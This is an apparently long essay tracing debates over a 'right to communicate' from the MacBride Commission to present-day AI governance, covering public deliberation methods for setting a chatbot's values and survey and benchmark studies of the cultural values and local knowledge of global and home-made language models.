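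The MacBride commissioners cautiously took up the idea of a right to communicate. The Irish campaigner Seán Ó Siochrú quotes their recommendation in an article published by the French association Vecam. It lists the rights to inform, to be informed, to privacy and to take part in public communication as "elements of a new concept, the right to communicate". The commissioners suggested only exploring the concept further, and did not say who would have the corresponding duty. They were clearer about what would make communication democratic. In a passage reprinted in Media Development's *Revisiting MacBride* (2021), they wrote that people and groups needed the chance to reply as well as wider access to existing media.

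Ó Siochrú argues that freedom of expression alone does not give them that chance. Laws against censorship work well among roughly equal speakers, but they do little to stop the loudest voices from drowning out the rest. A Quechua-speaking farmer in Peru may be free to say whatever she likes and still have no station that broadcasts in her language, no money for a telephone and nobody obliged to give her official information. He proposes enforcing rights that already exist on paper, such as the rights to use one's mother tongue, to privacy and to free primary education.

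Campaigners disagree about whether to add a new "right to communicate" to international law. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 accepts the phrase as an umbrella for existing rights, but it published concerns about a draft declaration by Cees Hamelink. Some caution makes sense, because governments negotiating a new right could use the occasion to weaken existing ones.

### Critics inside the information order

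In *Adiós a Aristóteles*, an essay for the MacBride Commission, the Bolivian scholar Luis Ramiro Beltrán (1979) worked out the fullest theory of public control. He complained that communication theory, from Aristotle to the American textbooks of the 1950s, had treated communication as one party sending a message to persuade another. Even feedback served the sender, who used it to learn whether the message had worked and to adjust the next one. Beltrán called this "vertical" communication. He thought the United States practised it on Latin America, and each Latin American elite practised it on its own population. A national news agency might end the vertical communication from the United States without changing how elites communicated with their own people.

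Beltrán wanted "horizontal" communication instead, based on access, participation and dialogue. People have access when they can effectively exercise their right to receive messages, participation when they can effectively exercise their right to send them, and dialogue when they can do both. He thought access was the easiest to achieve and participation the hardest. He expected a fair balance rather than perfect equality, and he had no objection to persuasion as long as each side could try to persuade the other.

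His examples were small projects. Peruvian farmers made their own videos with mobile equipment, and residents of poor districts ran neighbourhood newspapers and loudspeakers. In Uruguay, farm cooperatives exchanged cassettes in a national forum and chose the topics themselves. He admitted that such methods worked better in groups than in mass media, but he blamed this mainly on the owners of the mass media.

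George Verghese, who had demanded freedom and balance at home as well as abroad, advised governments to adopt national communication policies that drew in rural people and used traditional media and many languages. Herbert Schiller was blunter about governments that repressed their people in the name of culture. Cong quotes his view that liberation must oppose repressive authority "regardless whether it is exercised from within or outside the country". Gabriel García Márquez and Juan Somavia, the commission's Chilean member, called technology "neither neutral nor value-free" in a comment they added to the MacBride Report. They wrote that each society had to develop its own means of judging the alternatives.

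Colombia tried a form of public control over television. WACC's *The MacBride Report legacy and media democracy today* describes a 1985 law that defined television as a public service and set up a commission to oversee it. Universities, unions, artists, journalists, neighbourhood associations, parents and consumers all elected delegates, as did the Catholic Church, advertisers and advertising agencies. The law moved some control from ministers and owners to organised groups, but Colombians who belonged to none of these groups had no delegate.

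### Why these critics stayed on the margin

Supporters of the new order directed most of their effort against the former colonial powers and assumed that the newly independent state would bring about liberation. Cong adds that the question of domestic control came up mainly when Western opponents accused the movement of promoting censorship. A supporter who raised it in Paris therefore risked sounding like those opponents.

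The forum also mattered, because UNESCO's voting members were governments, and few ministers of information would have voted to share their powers with villagers and unions. Ó Siochrú finds that civil society was largely absent from the dispute, apart from journalists' organisations and some academics. From 1980 the talks also moved towards transmitters, training and money. Governments could count and deliver these, unlike "dialogue", and the West did not oppose them.

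Beltrán's programme would have reduced the control of both ministers and press owners, so neither had much reason to want it. Hamelink thought even the MacBride Report had underestimated the owners, and wrote in 1982 that the new order was likely to become "the order of the transnational corporations". During the 1980s and 1990s, lenders such as the World Bank pressed indebted countries to privatise their media, which left less for any public commission to supervise.

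The idea survived outside governments. The MacBride Round Table met every year from 1989 to 1999, and in 2001 community broadcasters, religious groups and internet activists launched a campaign for communication rights. They wanted the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003, to endorse a right to communicate. The World Press Freedom Committee, which had organised the Talloires meeting, called this an attempt to revive the information order. Delegates left out this right and instead declared communication "a fundamental social process".

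### What civil society groups ask of AI

In July 2026, as governments gathered in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) describes both as networks of digital rights and justice groups from developing countries. CIPESA (2026), an African policy organisation that belongs to the Global South Alliance, published the full text.

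The two networks declared that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". By their account, American and Chinese companies control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while people in poor countries supply minerals, land, water and badly paid labour without a say in the results. They made five demands:

1. developers should end "AI extractivism" and apply the precautionary principle, under which the makers of a risky system have to act before anybody has proved the harm;
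2. rich countries, which bear more responsibility, should help pay for locally led models and infrastructure in poor ones;
3. governments should halt the sale and use of systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as social scoring, and adopt a binding treaty on multinational companies;
4. communities should have the right to decide how others use and reuse their data;
5. governments should build a public computing facility, a "CERN for AI", that researchers from developing countries can use.

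Only the fourth demand gives a community power over anything that goes into a model, and none mentions the value target. Under these terms, a village could control its recordings and still have no influence on how a chatbot answers questions about marriage or God. The networks seem to see ownership and money as the root of the problem and to expect better values once those are addressed. The information order's advocates had similar expectations for equipment.

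They also rely on the state more than their language suggests. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an earlier submission to the same talks, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked for innovation to rest on the "full sovereignty of all nations and peoples", without explaining what happens when a nation's government and one of its peoples disagree. It recommended building on the BRICS leaders' statement, which affirms the leading role of governments. It was more specific about procedure, asking for at least half of the speaking time to go to non-governmental participants and for a summary that records disagreements as well as agreements. Other groups, in a paper hosted by CCG Delhi, proposed a separate track for citizens.

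After the meeting, five coalitions wrote a joint assessment, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that governments and others had few chances to talk directly. They also noted that 2.2 billion people are still offline. These people leave little trace in training data, and connecting them will not by itself fill the gap, which may grow as developers train new models on the output of older ones. The coalitions therefore want governments to treat data collected with the consent of under-documented people as basic infrastructure, alongside cables.

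Lee Kwang-suk, a South Korean professor, applies the argument to his country's sovereign AI programme. In his 2026 한겨레21 magazine column, *소버린 AI 시대, 우리가 기억해야 할 것들* ("Things We Must Remember in the Age of Sovereign AI"), he recalls the amateurs and student computer clubs of the 1980s who wrote Korean character codes and word processors and gave them away. He hears almost no such voices in today's programme, which officials and large companies run. Citizens appear in it as a source of data, and few people ask whether those citizens consented or will share in the profits.

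Lee accepts that dependence is a danger. He was writing about two weeks after the American government suddenly barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models on security grounds, a restriction it then partly lifted. But he doubts that a Korean company would serve all Koreans. A model built around standard Korean may neglect regional dialects, the speech of different generations and classes, and migrants' languages. He also asks who will define "our own values" if the model's makers promise to teach it those values.

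### Two language projects

Some communities already control recordings of their own languages. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of the Māori language to read phrases aloud and send in the recordings. About 2,500 people took part and produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. Te Hiku used it to train a program that turns spoken Māori into text with about 92% accuracy. It holds the recordings as a guardian for the speakers, and its licence lets outsiders use them only in ways that benefit Māori. Te Hiku declined a foreign data company's offer to pay for recordings by the hour.

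Masakhane, a volunteer network that began in 2019, works on African languages in a more open way. By 2020 it had more than 400 members in about 20 countries, many without formal training in the field, and had published translation benchmarks for over 30 languages. Members choose which languages and problems to work on, and native speakers write and check much of the data. The network usually publishes its results for anyone to use, including the large companies whose neglect of African languages prompted the project.

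Masakhane is closer to Masmoudi's view of information, and Te Hiku to Hamelink's. Te Hiku can stop a use it dislikes, which Masakhane cannot, but it has to spend time policing its licence and reaches fewer people. Both control the language data and tools they make, but neither tries to control how a general chatbot answers a moral question. A public that wanted that control would have to work on post-training.

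### How a public could set a value target

Organisers first have to choose the people. Volunteers are unsuitable because they tend to have strong opinions and free time. Organisers can instead invite people at random and then balance the group by age, sex, region, education and so on. A random sample of 1,000 gives a result within about three percentage points of the true figure, nineteen times out of twenty. But a minority that makes up 2% of the country has only 20 members in that sample, and the margin for them is about 22 points. To find out what such a minority thinks, organisers have to recruit extra members of it.

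Next, the participants deliberate. A poll collects the opinions people already have, but members of a citizens' assembly study evidence, question experts and listen to each other before they vote. Ireland used one to consider abortion, a question at least as divisive as any that a chatbot faces. In April 2017, 64% of an assembly of randomly chosen citizens voted to permit abortion without restriction as to reasons. A year later, 66.4% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban. The close match suggests that a small group can stand in for a country if its members are well chosen, though one case is not proof.

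Someone must then turn the public's views into rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. Software grouped people who voted alike, and the organisers kept the statements that had support in every group. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

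AI can also help with the drafting. In experiments that Google DeepMind published in 2024, more than 5,000 people in Britain discussed contested questions in small groups. A model wrote statements meant to win the whole group's support, and participants preferred them to a human mediator's in 56% of comparisons. That is a modest lead, but drafting with a model is also much cheaper.

A model is then trained on the public's rules in the same way as on a company's specification. Anthropic trained one small model on the American participants' rules and another on its own rules. The two did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the publicly guided model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, such as age and disability. A public without an open-weight model needs a company willing to do the training.

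Finally, the public has to check the finished model. Organisers could put contested questions to it, show the answers to a fresh sample of citizens and publish how often the model followed the rules. They would need to repeat this with every new version, because otherwise the participants would only have given advice.

OpenAI tried a shorter procedure in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank four possible answers to sensitive questions and to explain their choices. It then had a model rank the same answers by the company's Model Spec and looked for places where the two rankings differed. Participants mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. Participants were more willing than OpenAI to allow political content tailored to particular groups, but the company kept its limits on such content because it feared large-scale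 persuasion.

That may well have been the right decision, but the company made it. Its staff chose the method, interpreted the disagreements and decided which changes to make. Beltrán would have recognised this as the old kind of feedback, which helps a sender adjust the message. A sample of that size, spread across the world, also leaves too few people in most countries to set a national value target. But the exercise does show that a company can find out within months where its rules depart from public opinion.

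### When a country disagrees with itself

All these methods have to deal with disagreement, and there is a lot of it within countries. Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman combined 558 studies of cultural values, mostly about work, and found in 2016 that roughly 80% of the variation lay within countries rather than between them. Nationality is therefore a weak predictor of a person's values. Using three large international surveys, the psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz similarly concluded that, of the values they examined, only conformity looked like a good marker of national culture.

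Such an average can hide sharp differences on particular issues. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 2019 whether society should accept homosexuality, 94% in Sweden said yes, compared with 9% in Indonesia. A model that gave the Swedish answer in Indonesia would contradict most of its users there. But in South Korea the figure was 44%, so neither answer would represent the country. The case for a national value target is strongest where most of a country agrees and gets weaker as opinion approaches an even split.

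Suppose that in some country 60% of people believe grown children should look after ageing parents at home, and the other 40% think a good care home is just as right. A woman asks a chatbot what she should do about her father. We can say the model fails her if it tells her the opposite of what she believes on reflection.

If the model always gives the majority's answer, it fails the whole minority, which is 40% of users. Answering at random in proportion, so that 60% of replies favour home care, might seem fairer to a designer because it spreads the failures more evenly, but it fails more users overall. It fails the majority 40% of the time and the minority 60% of the time, which comes to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 48% of users. The same is true of any uneven split. If the majority's share is *p*, the first rule fails 1 − *p* of users and the second fails 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is larger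 whenever *p* is more than half.

The model could also present both views, so that nobody hears only the opposing side. But some people want a straight answer, and others think it wrong even to treat the question as open. If a quarter of the people on each side count a two-sided reply as a failure, this rule fails 25% of users. It does better than the majority rule as long as fewer than 40% object.

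Users could instead tell the model which outlook to take. Suppose a fifth of each group never changes the setting and gets the majority's answer by default. The model then fails only that fifth of the minority, or 8% of all users if the minority is 40%.

| Rule | Majority failed | Minority failed | All users failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's answer | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Answer at random, in proportion | 40% | 60% | 48% |
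| Present both views, if a quarter of users object | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Let users choose, if a fifth never do | 0% | 20% | 8% |

User choice does best on this measure, but the measure is based on the assumption that a good answer is one the user already agrees with. People sometimes ask because they want to hear the other side, and a model that always agrees with them may leave neighbours less able to understand each other. User choice also cannot settle matters a society has to decide together, such as what a school tutor teaches a whole class. Presenting both views looks like the better default for contested questions, with the option to choose a single view for those who want it.

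The problem grows when a value target covers many issues. If a country splits 60 to 40 on each of ten unrelated questions, only about 1 in 165 citizens (0.6 to the tenth power) would side with the majority on all ten. Real opinions are correlated, so the actual share would be higher, but a target made up of majority views might still describe hardly anyone.

### Cost, organisers and minorities

Critics can point out that consulting the public takes money and time. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic methods. That $1 million total is very little beside the cost of training a leading model, but it would have paid for Votee AI's Cantonese model four times over. A serious assembly also needs weeks of its members' time, and a company may release several models before the assembly finishes. The sensible answer is to ask the public about lasting principles and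 the most contested subjects, and to leave the rest to the staff who write the specification.

Organisers are a harder problem because they can steer the result without cheating. They decide which questions to ask, which experts to invite and when two statements mean the same thing. In the 2023 experiment, the organisers removed duplicates and reworded the public's statements to suit the training method. A government could hold an assembly and keep every issue it cares about off the agenda. Publishing the raw votes and the edits helps, as does letting participants add to the agenda. The same concern applies to civil society groups, since no electorate chose the two networks that spoke for "the people of the South" in Geneva.

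The most serious objection is that a public can be as intolerant of minorities as a minister can. If most people in a country despise a religious sect, a value target that accurately reflects their views will reproduce their contempt. Looking for statements that every opinion group supports protects minorities large enough to form a group, but the software may never detect a minority that makes up 2% of the sample. The method also tends to drop statements that divide people, which leaves the model without guidance on the contested questions where it needs it. Most supporters of public control would therefore require the public's decisions to meet a minimum standard of human rights. A court or some other body has to interpret that standard, so the public does not have complete control.

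The method also depends on free speech. Irish citizens could safely debate abortion on camera. If an assembly in Bangkok discussed how a chatbot should answer the student's question about the king, any member who spoke too frankly could go to prison, and the organisers could not tell whether the others agreed with the law or feared it.

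## Do foreign systems carry foreign values, and do home-made ones correct this?

Supporters of national control assume that AI from abroad carries foreign values and that home-made AI would carry the right ones. Advocates of the new information order assumed much the same about television and news. They had good evidence about who supplied the programmes but much less about how the programmes affected people.

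### Television, news and *Dallas*

The Finnish researchers Kaarle Nordenstreng and Tapio Varis asked broadcasters in about fifty countries what they had shown in the early 1970s and where it came from. UNESCO published the results in 1974 as *Television Traffic – A One-Way Street?* Imported programmes filled 84% of broadcasting time in Guatemala and 78% in Singapore, but only 1 or 2% in the United States. American companies sold about 150,000 hours a year abroad, nearly four times as much as Britain and France together. This was the best evidence that advocates of a new information order had, and it showed that the dependence on foreign programmes was real. But Nordenstreng and Varis counted only hours on air, so they could not tell how many people watched the programmes or whether viewers were changed by them.

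A later UNESCO project, *Foreign News in the Media* (1985), gave the advocates less support. Research teams coded foreign news that newspapers and broadcasters in 29 countries carried in 1979. Editors nearly everywhere, including in Nigeria and the United States, gave the most space to their own region and to politics. Robert Stevenson, who worked on the American part, concluded that Western media were not singling out poor countries for coverage of coups and disasters, since editors in poor countries made similar choices. Advocates could reply that those editors were choosing from what the Western agencies sent them. The coders could not settle this, because newspapers often printed agency copy without crediting it.

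In the 1980s Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz, two communication scholars in Jerusalem, watched an episode of *Dallas*, the American serial about a rich oil family, with small groups of friends and recorded the conversations afterwards. The groups included Israeli Arabs, Jews from Morocco, recent immigrants from the Soviet Union, kibbutz members and Americans in Los Angeles. Arab and Moroccan viewers mostly retold the plot as a story about family. The Soviet immigrants looked for the message the producers wanted to plant. The Americans and kibbutz members talked more about the characters' psychology and the business of making television. One Arab group remembered that a runaway wife had gone back to her father, although in the episode she had moved in with her former lover and his father.

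This helped the defenders of free flow, because an American programme evidently did not instil American values in everyone who watched it. But one evening's conversation cannot show the effect of watching imported serials for ten years, and viewers who reinterpret a plot still spend their evening watching an imported programme.

A chatbot probably leaves less room for reinterpretation, because it answers one person's question directly and often gives advice. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. One session cannot show a lasting change, but the result is a reason to take a model's values more seriously than a soap opera's.

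### Turning answers into a distance

People who argue about culture and AI often confuse three things. A model knows Thai culture if it can explain why Thais use special words for the king's meals. It shares Thai values if it answers contested questions roughly as Thais do. It repeats the government's line if it tells Thai users what officials want them to hear. A model can know a culture without sharing its values, so a foreign model that knew the royal vocabulary perfectly could still recommend that Thailand become a republic.

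Most researchers who measure models' values use a questionnaire that people have already answered. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, took 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which interviewed more than 1,000 people in each of 66 countries and regions. They asked each model to divide 100% among the possible answers to a question, then measured how much of that 100% they would have to move between answers to match a country's responses.

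Suppose a question has four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". People in a country split 40, 30, 20 and 10%, while the model's answers split 70, 20, 10 and 0%. To match the country, 30 points must move from the first answer to the second, 20 from the second to the third and 10 from the third to the fourth. In total, 60 points move one step, so the distance is 0.6. The largest possible distance is 3, when everyone in the country chooses one extreme and the model always chooses the other. The score is therefore 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Even countries that disagree a good deal have overlapping answers, so scores tend to bunch near the top, and a gap of 0.1 is large.

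Other researchers use the six dimensions of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who began by comparing the attitudes of IBM's employees around the world. The dimensions are power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (competitiveness and clear gender roles), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. His 2013 questionnaire has 24 questions on these, four per dimension, with answers from 1 to 5. Researchers average the answers to each question and put the averages into a formula. For power distance it is:

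35 × (question 7 − question 2) + 25 × (question 20 − question 23) + a constant

Question 7 asks how important it is that your boss consults you. If a model's average answer moves half a point towards "not important", its power distance score rises by 17.5 points. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores on all six dimensions.

The formulas multiply small differences, so one or two questions can decide a score. Hofstede also designed the questionnaire to compare matched groups of people, such as employees doing the same job in different countries, and a chatbot has no matching group.

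### Whose answers the models resemble

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. They collected 50 sets of answers from each model without mentioning a country, and compared the results with those for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States.

Five of the eight models lay nearest the United States. The closest was a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with a total distance of 52 points, or fewer than nine per dimension. OpenAI's GPT-5 was at 87 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 114. Two American models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, were nearest Iran. The French company Mistral's model was not close to any of the six countries. DeepSeek's models lay furthest from China, by more than 40 points per dimension on average. The comparison covered only six countries, so adding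 another might have changed which country was nearest to a given model.

Liu and colleagues found a similar lean with a different survey and many more countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 with the United States and 0.79 with both Egypt and Myanmar, and its pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's. For most countries, especially developing ones, the average of people's answers across all the countries surveyed was a better match than DeepSeek-R1's answers. So the models were not simply reflecting an average world opinion that happened to be nearer to some countries than to others.

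*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares the default answers of 21 models with people's preferences. In nearly every language, the models' answers were mostly secular and favoured self-expression over material security and tradition. The exception was Hindi, in which some models turned more traditional. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises an earlier test in which models' default answers reflected Western European values. "American" may therefore be too narrow a name for this lean, though the difference may not matter to a critic in Cairo.

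Advocates of national AI usually expect a model to reflect the values of its country of origin. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models do. The researchers took 281 statements from Kialo, an online debating site, and asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed. The American models generally agreed that "unpaid internships should be banned", while the Chinese ones tended to disagree, which the researchers read as greater acceptance of hierarchy. On all six of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do.

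That comparison included only the statements on which the groups gave different answers, so it shows the direction of their disagreements but not how often they disagreed. When Negru and colleagues used all the relevant statements, Qwen still followed the Chinese pattern, but DeepSeek did not. It scored low on power distance and masculinity and was the most indulgent of the four models. The four models had also helped decide which answers counted as hierarchical or indulgent. Human annotators checked a sample, but they came from the United States and Europe.

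A developer's nationality therefore predicts a model's values only loosely. Chinese and American developers train on much of the same web text, and their choices in post-training can push a model either way. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek filtered text with specifically American views out of the training data for its earlier model DeepSeek-V2. The company's later models still came out close to the United States on both questionnaires. Those tests did not include V2, so they cannot show how much the filter achieved.

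### Steering by country and by language

If a short instruction could remove the foreign lean, governments would have less need to build their own models. Luther and Brown repeated their test, telling each model to adopt the culture of each of the six countries in turn, and seven of the eight models came closer to the requested cultures overall. Among the models that had started reasonably close to some country, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved the most. Its total distance across the six countries fell from 1,037 points to 792, which still leaves an average of 132 points per country. Llama 3.1 moved away from the requested culture in five cases out of six.

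The results also varied by country. The models' answers moved 22% closer to India and 19% closer to Japan, but when the models were supposed to be French, their answers moved 14% further from France. Every model then ended up closer to the United States than to France. In the earlier test that *Measuring the Machine* summarises, naming a country improved the match for more than 70% of countries but did not remove the bias.

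Users may also get different values by writing in their own language. Liu and colleagues tested eight languages in ten countries and found that using the survey's language improved the match between models' answers and people's answers in more than 82% of 240 cases. Asking in Chinese instead of English raised the models' average match with China from 0.812 to 0.837. An English instruction to answer as a Chinese person worked about as well. The best result, 0.877, came from asking in Chinese, instructing the models to answer as Chinese people, and giving five examples of how people in China had answered.

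Negru and colleagues found that for most models and dimensions, switching between English and Chinese made no significant difference. The two results are compatible, because a test with fewer questions could easily miss the gain from Chinese alone. That gain was about 0.025, less than a quarter of the gap between DeepSeek-R1's scores with the United States and Egypt. Language does seem to affect a model's answers, but a Thai user who asks in Thai should not expect answers that reflect Thai values.

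### Whether the scores are stable

A model's score on a test of values may change with the wording of the task. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, reviewed fourteen earlier tests of models' values and found that only three reported any statistics on reliability. They built their own test of 224 short scenarios, each offering two reasonable courses of action, one more obedient or religious and the other more independent or secular. Twenty models chose between them when advising, when acting as a user's agent, when choosing on someone else's behalf and when judging another person's behaviour.

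On average, models chose the independent or secular option 57% of the time as agents and 80% of the time when judging other people. One Russian model's score on religion differed by half the scale between roles. An official therefore learns little from a score such as "57% liberal" without knowing which role the model was in.

The order of the models held up better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second on both scales in every role, while GPT-5 stayed in the bottom quarter on the scale from obedience to independence. Their makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are both in San Francisco, which again suggests that companies matter as well as countries. Models in the middle moved a lot, some by 9 to 14 places out of 20, so small differences in rank are not meaningful. Translating the scenarios into Russian moved the scores of eleven models by about three percentage points on average, and the Russian-built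 ones did not react distinctively.

The test has weaknesses that its makers mostly acknowledge. No people have taken it, so it cannot show whether a model's answers are close to those of people in Russia or anywhere else. The independent or secular option also came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a program could identify it, and the order never changed in the main test, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look liberal.

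Didenko and colleagues cite an evaluation of 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires, in which response habits accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's. Hofstede's formulas cancel some of this effect by subtracting one answer from another. Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers and found that the pattern across countries hardly changed. The lean towards the United States is therefore unlikely to be just an artefact of these habits, though its exact size is uncertain.

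A questionnaire can also be a poor guide to how people behave. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their values, then ranked the values that mattered in concrete situations, such as a family dispute. In 53% of cases, the questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would put first, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants put conformity ahead of independence on questions of law and justice, but well behind it on personal life choices.

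So a model could match South Korea's questionnaire answers perfectly and still give a Korean woman advice about her father that few Koreans would give. Yao and colleagues add that differences between groups within a country were nearly as large as those between countries. A better test would ask models for advice on realistic problems and have people from the country judge it, but this is slower and costs more.

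### What home-made models know about home

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that countries need for their own AI, told a government summit in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this sort of claim by comparing ten models in six languages on 787 multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. One Korean question asked which of four festivals was not among the great holidays of the Joseon dynasty.

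The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with the strongest home model in each language, or the nearest regional one. Its last column gives the usual 95% margin of error for the difference between two such scores.

| Language (questions) | Home or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean (145) | HyperCLOVA X (Naver) | 71.72% | 87.59% | −15.87 | ±9.1 |
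| Thai (227) | Typhoon (SCBX) | 45.82% | 72.69% | −26.87 | ±8.7 |
| Norwegian (101) | Nordic-Llama3 (AI Sweden) | 61.39% | 95.05% | −33.66 | ±10.4 |
| French (105) | Mistral Large | 95.24% | 98.10% | −2.86 | ±4.8 |
| Chinese (109) | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85.32% | 81.65% | +3.67 | ±9.8 |

GPT-4o's leads in Korean, Thai and Norwegian are much too large to be luck. Qwen2 leads in Chinese by only four questions. Even if it answered every question that GPT-4o got right plus four more, a gap that lopsided would arise by chance about one time in eight. The French result is a tie as well. Korea's best-known model of the time therefore did worse on questions about Korea than an American model, while the Chinese model's lead on questions about China is weak evidence that it was better.

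Size explains part of this. Typhoon and the Nordic model are small, with about eight billion parameters, and GPT-4o is presumably far larger. Home-made models sometimes had an advantage over models other than GPT-4o. HyperCLOVA X beat large French and Chinese models on Korean questions by more than 14 points. A Chinese model with seven billion parameters got the same Chinese score as a much larger model from the same family, and beat every foreign model except GPT-4o by a wide margin.

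The adapted models scored slightly lower than the model they were built from. Typhoon is Meta's Llama 3 trained further on Thai text, and the Nordic model is Llama 3 trained further on text in Nordic languages. Typhoon scored 45.82% on the Thai questions, while the Llama 3 model of the same size scored 47.14%. On the Norwegian questions, the Nordic model scored 61.39% and Llama 3 scored 62.38%. The extra training added no measurable knowledge of either country. For a government that hopes to get a national model by lightly retraining a foreign one, this is more discouraging than losing to GPT-4o.

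On average, the ten models scored 77.33% in their home language and 64.95% in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). The questions also varied in difficulty between languages, and the American models' near-perfect scores in English raised the home average.

Fifteen native speakers then rated the models' written answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. GPT-4o scored 4.8 for the cultural fit of its answers about Korean customs, and HyperCLOVA X scored 4.3. HyperCLOVA X did better at continuing a passage from a Korean novel, scoring 4.7 to GPT-4o's 4.3. One Korean model advised wedding guests to wear traditional dress, which guests at Korean weddings seldom do. Each country had only two or three raters, so these scores are best treated as anecdotes, apart from extreme cases such as the Nordic model's 1.8 in Norwegian against GPT-4o's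 5. Chae and colleagues also found that models adapted for one country were often easier to trick into harmful answers than the models they were based on.

Exam questions may overstate how well global models know a culture. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that famous history and literature are all over the web, so tests built on them fail to separate models that know a culture from those that have only read about it. An American model can learn the holidays of the Joseon dynasty from an encyclopaedia, but it is harder for it to learn what to wear to a colleague's wedding in Korea.

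### Newer models and unspoken customs

All ten models in the main Seoul test date from 2024. The researchers added two from the end of that year, and LG's EXAONE 3.5 scored 75.19% on the Korean questions against 73.02% for a Llama model twice its size. The lead is within the margin of error, but matching the larger model is progress.

The best newer evidence is less encouraging for home-made models. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a local taboo that nobody has asked about. Native speakers helped choose 100 scenarios for each of ten countries. In a French scenario, a user might plan to give chrysanthemums, which are flowers for the dead in France, as a thank-you gift. The taboo is a minor detail in a longer request, and a model gets credit for pointing it out.

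Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 76.1% of the taboos on average, the best result among ten global models. The researchers also tested 27 home-made models from nine countries, each on its own country. Most detected fewer than 15%, and several detected none. The weak models included large ones from Korea, India and Japan, with 100 billion parameters or more. Some leading global models did just as badly. Mistral Large 3, a French model that the researchers counted as global, detected 11% of the French taboos.

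Global models recognised 83.2% of the taboos on average when a short question was only about the taboo, but 49.9% when the same taboo was part of a longer task, so they often failed to apply what they knew. They also served some countries much worse than others, noticing American taboos most often, at 69.5%, and Indian ones least, at 37.7%. A better home-made model would help Indians more than Americans or Koreans, but India's own models have not yet closed the gap.

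AI models tend to know more about a culture when asked in its own language, but their greater proficiency in English can hide this. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) covers about 80 models, some of them adapted to Arabic, Greek, Persian or Polish. All were consistently more proficient in English, but nearly all showed the local-language advantage once this was accounted for. In everyday use, weaker fluency in the local language can outweigh that advantage. Choi and colleagues found that models noticed more taboos in non-European countries when the request was in English.

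Some of their scenarios involve laws, including those against insulting a monarch. A model's warning to a traveller about such a law shows that it has information about the country, but not that it favours the law.

### Whether home-made models share home values

There is much less evidence on values than on knowledge. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which even models trained only on Arabic text showed Western biases. This is probably because much of the Arabic text on the web is translated or is about Western films, companies and news.

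Yao and colleagues tested whether models, including regional ones and ones trained on cultural data, could stand in for people in their four Asian countries. Telling the models which culture and kind of person to represent improved the match, but a small random sample of participants would still have matched the full group much better than any of the models did. The models' answers were closer to what participants thought their society expected than to what participants valued themselves, and closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older people. A model that aims to be authentically Korean may therefore reproduce how Koreans see other Koreans.

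More local data did not reliably help either. Spliethöver and colleagues tested whether models could tell which stereotypes people recognise in the United States, the Netherlands and China. The models too often said that people recognised a stereotype when they did not. Asked in English about the United States, GPT-5.2 correctly ruled out only 13% of the stereotypes that Americans do not recognise. The researchers then trained three smaller models on extra material in English, Dutch or Chinese, starting at 10,000 examples and going up to 200,000 for English and Dutch. Further training tended to reduce these errors, but adding more data did not consistently help. The extra material was not about stereotypes, so examples chosen for the purpose might work better.

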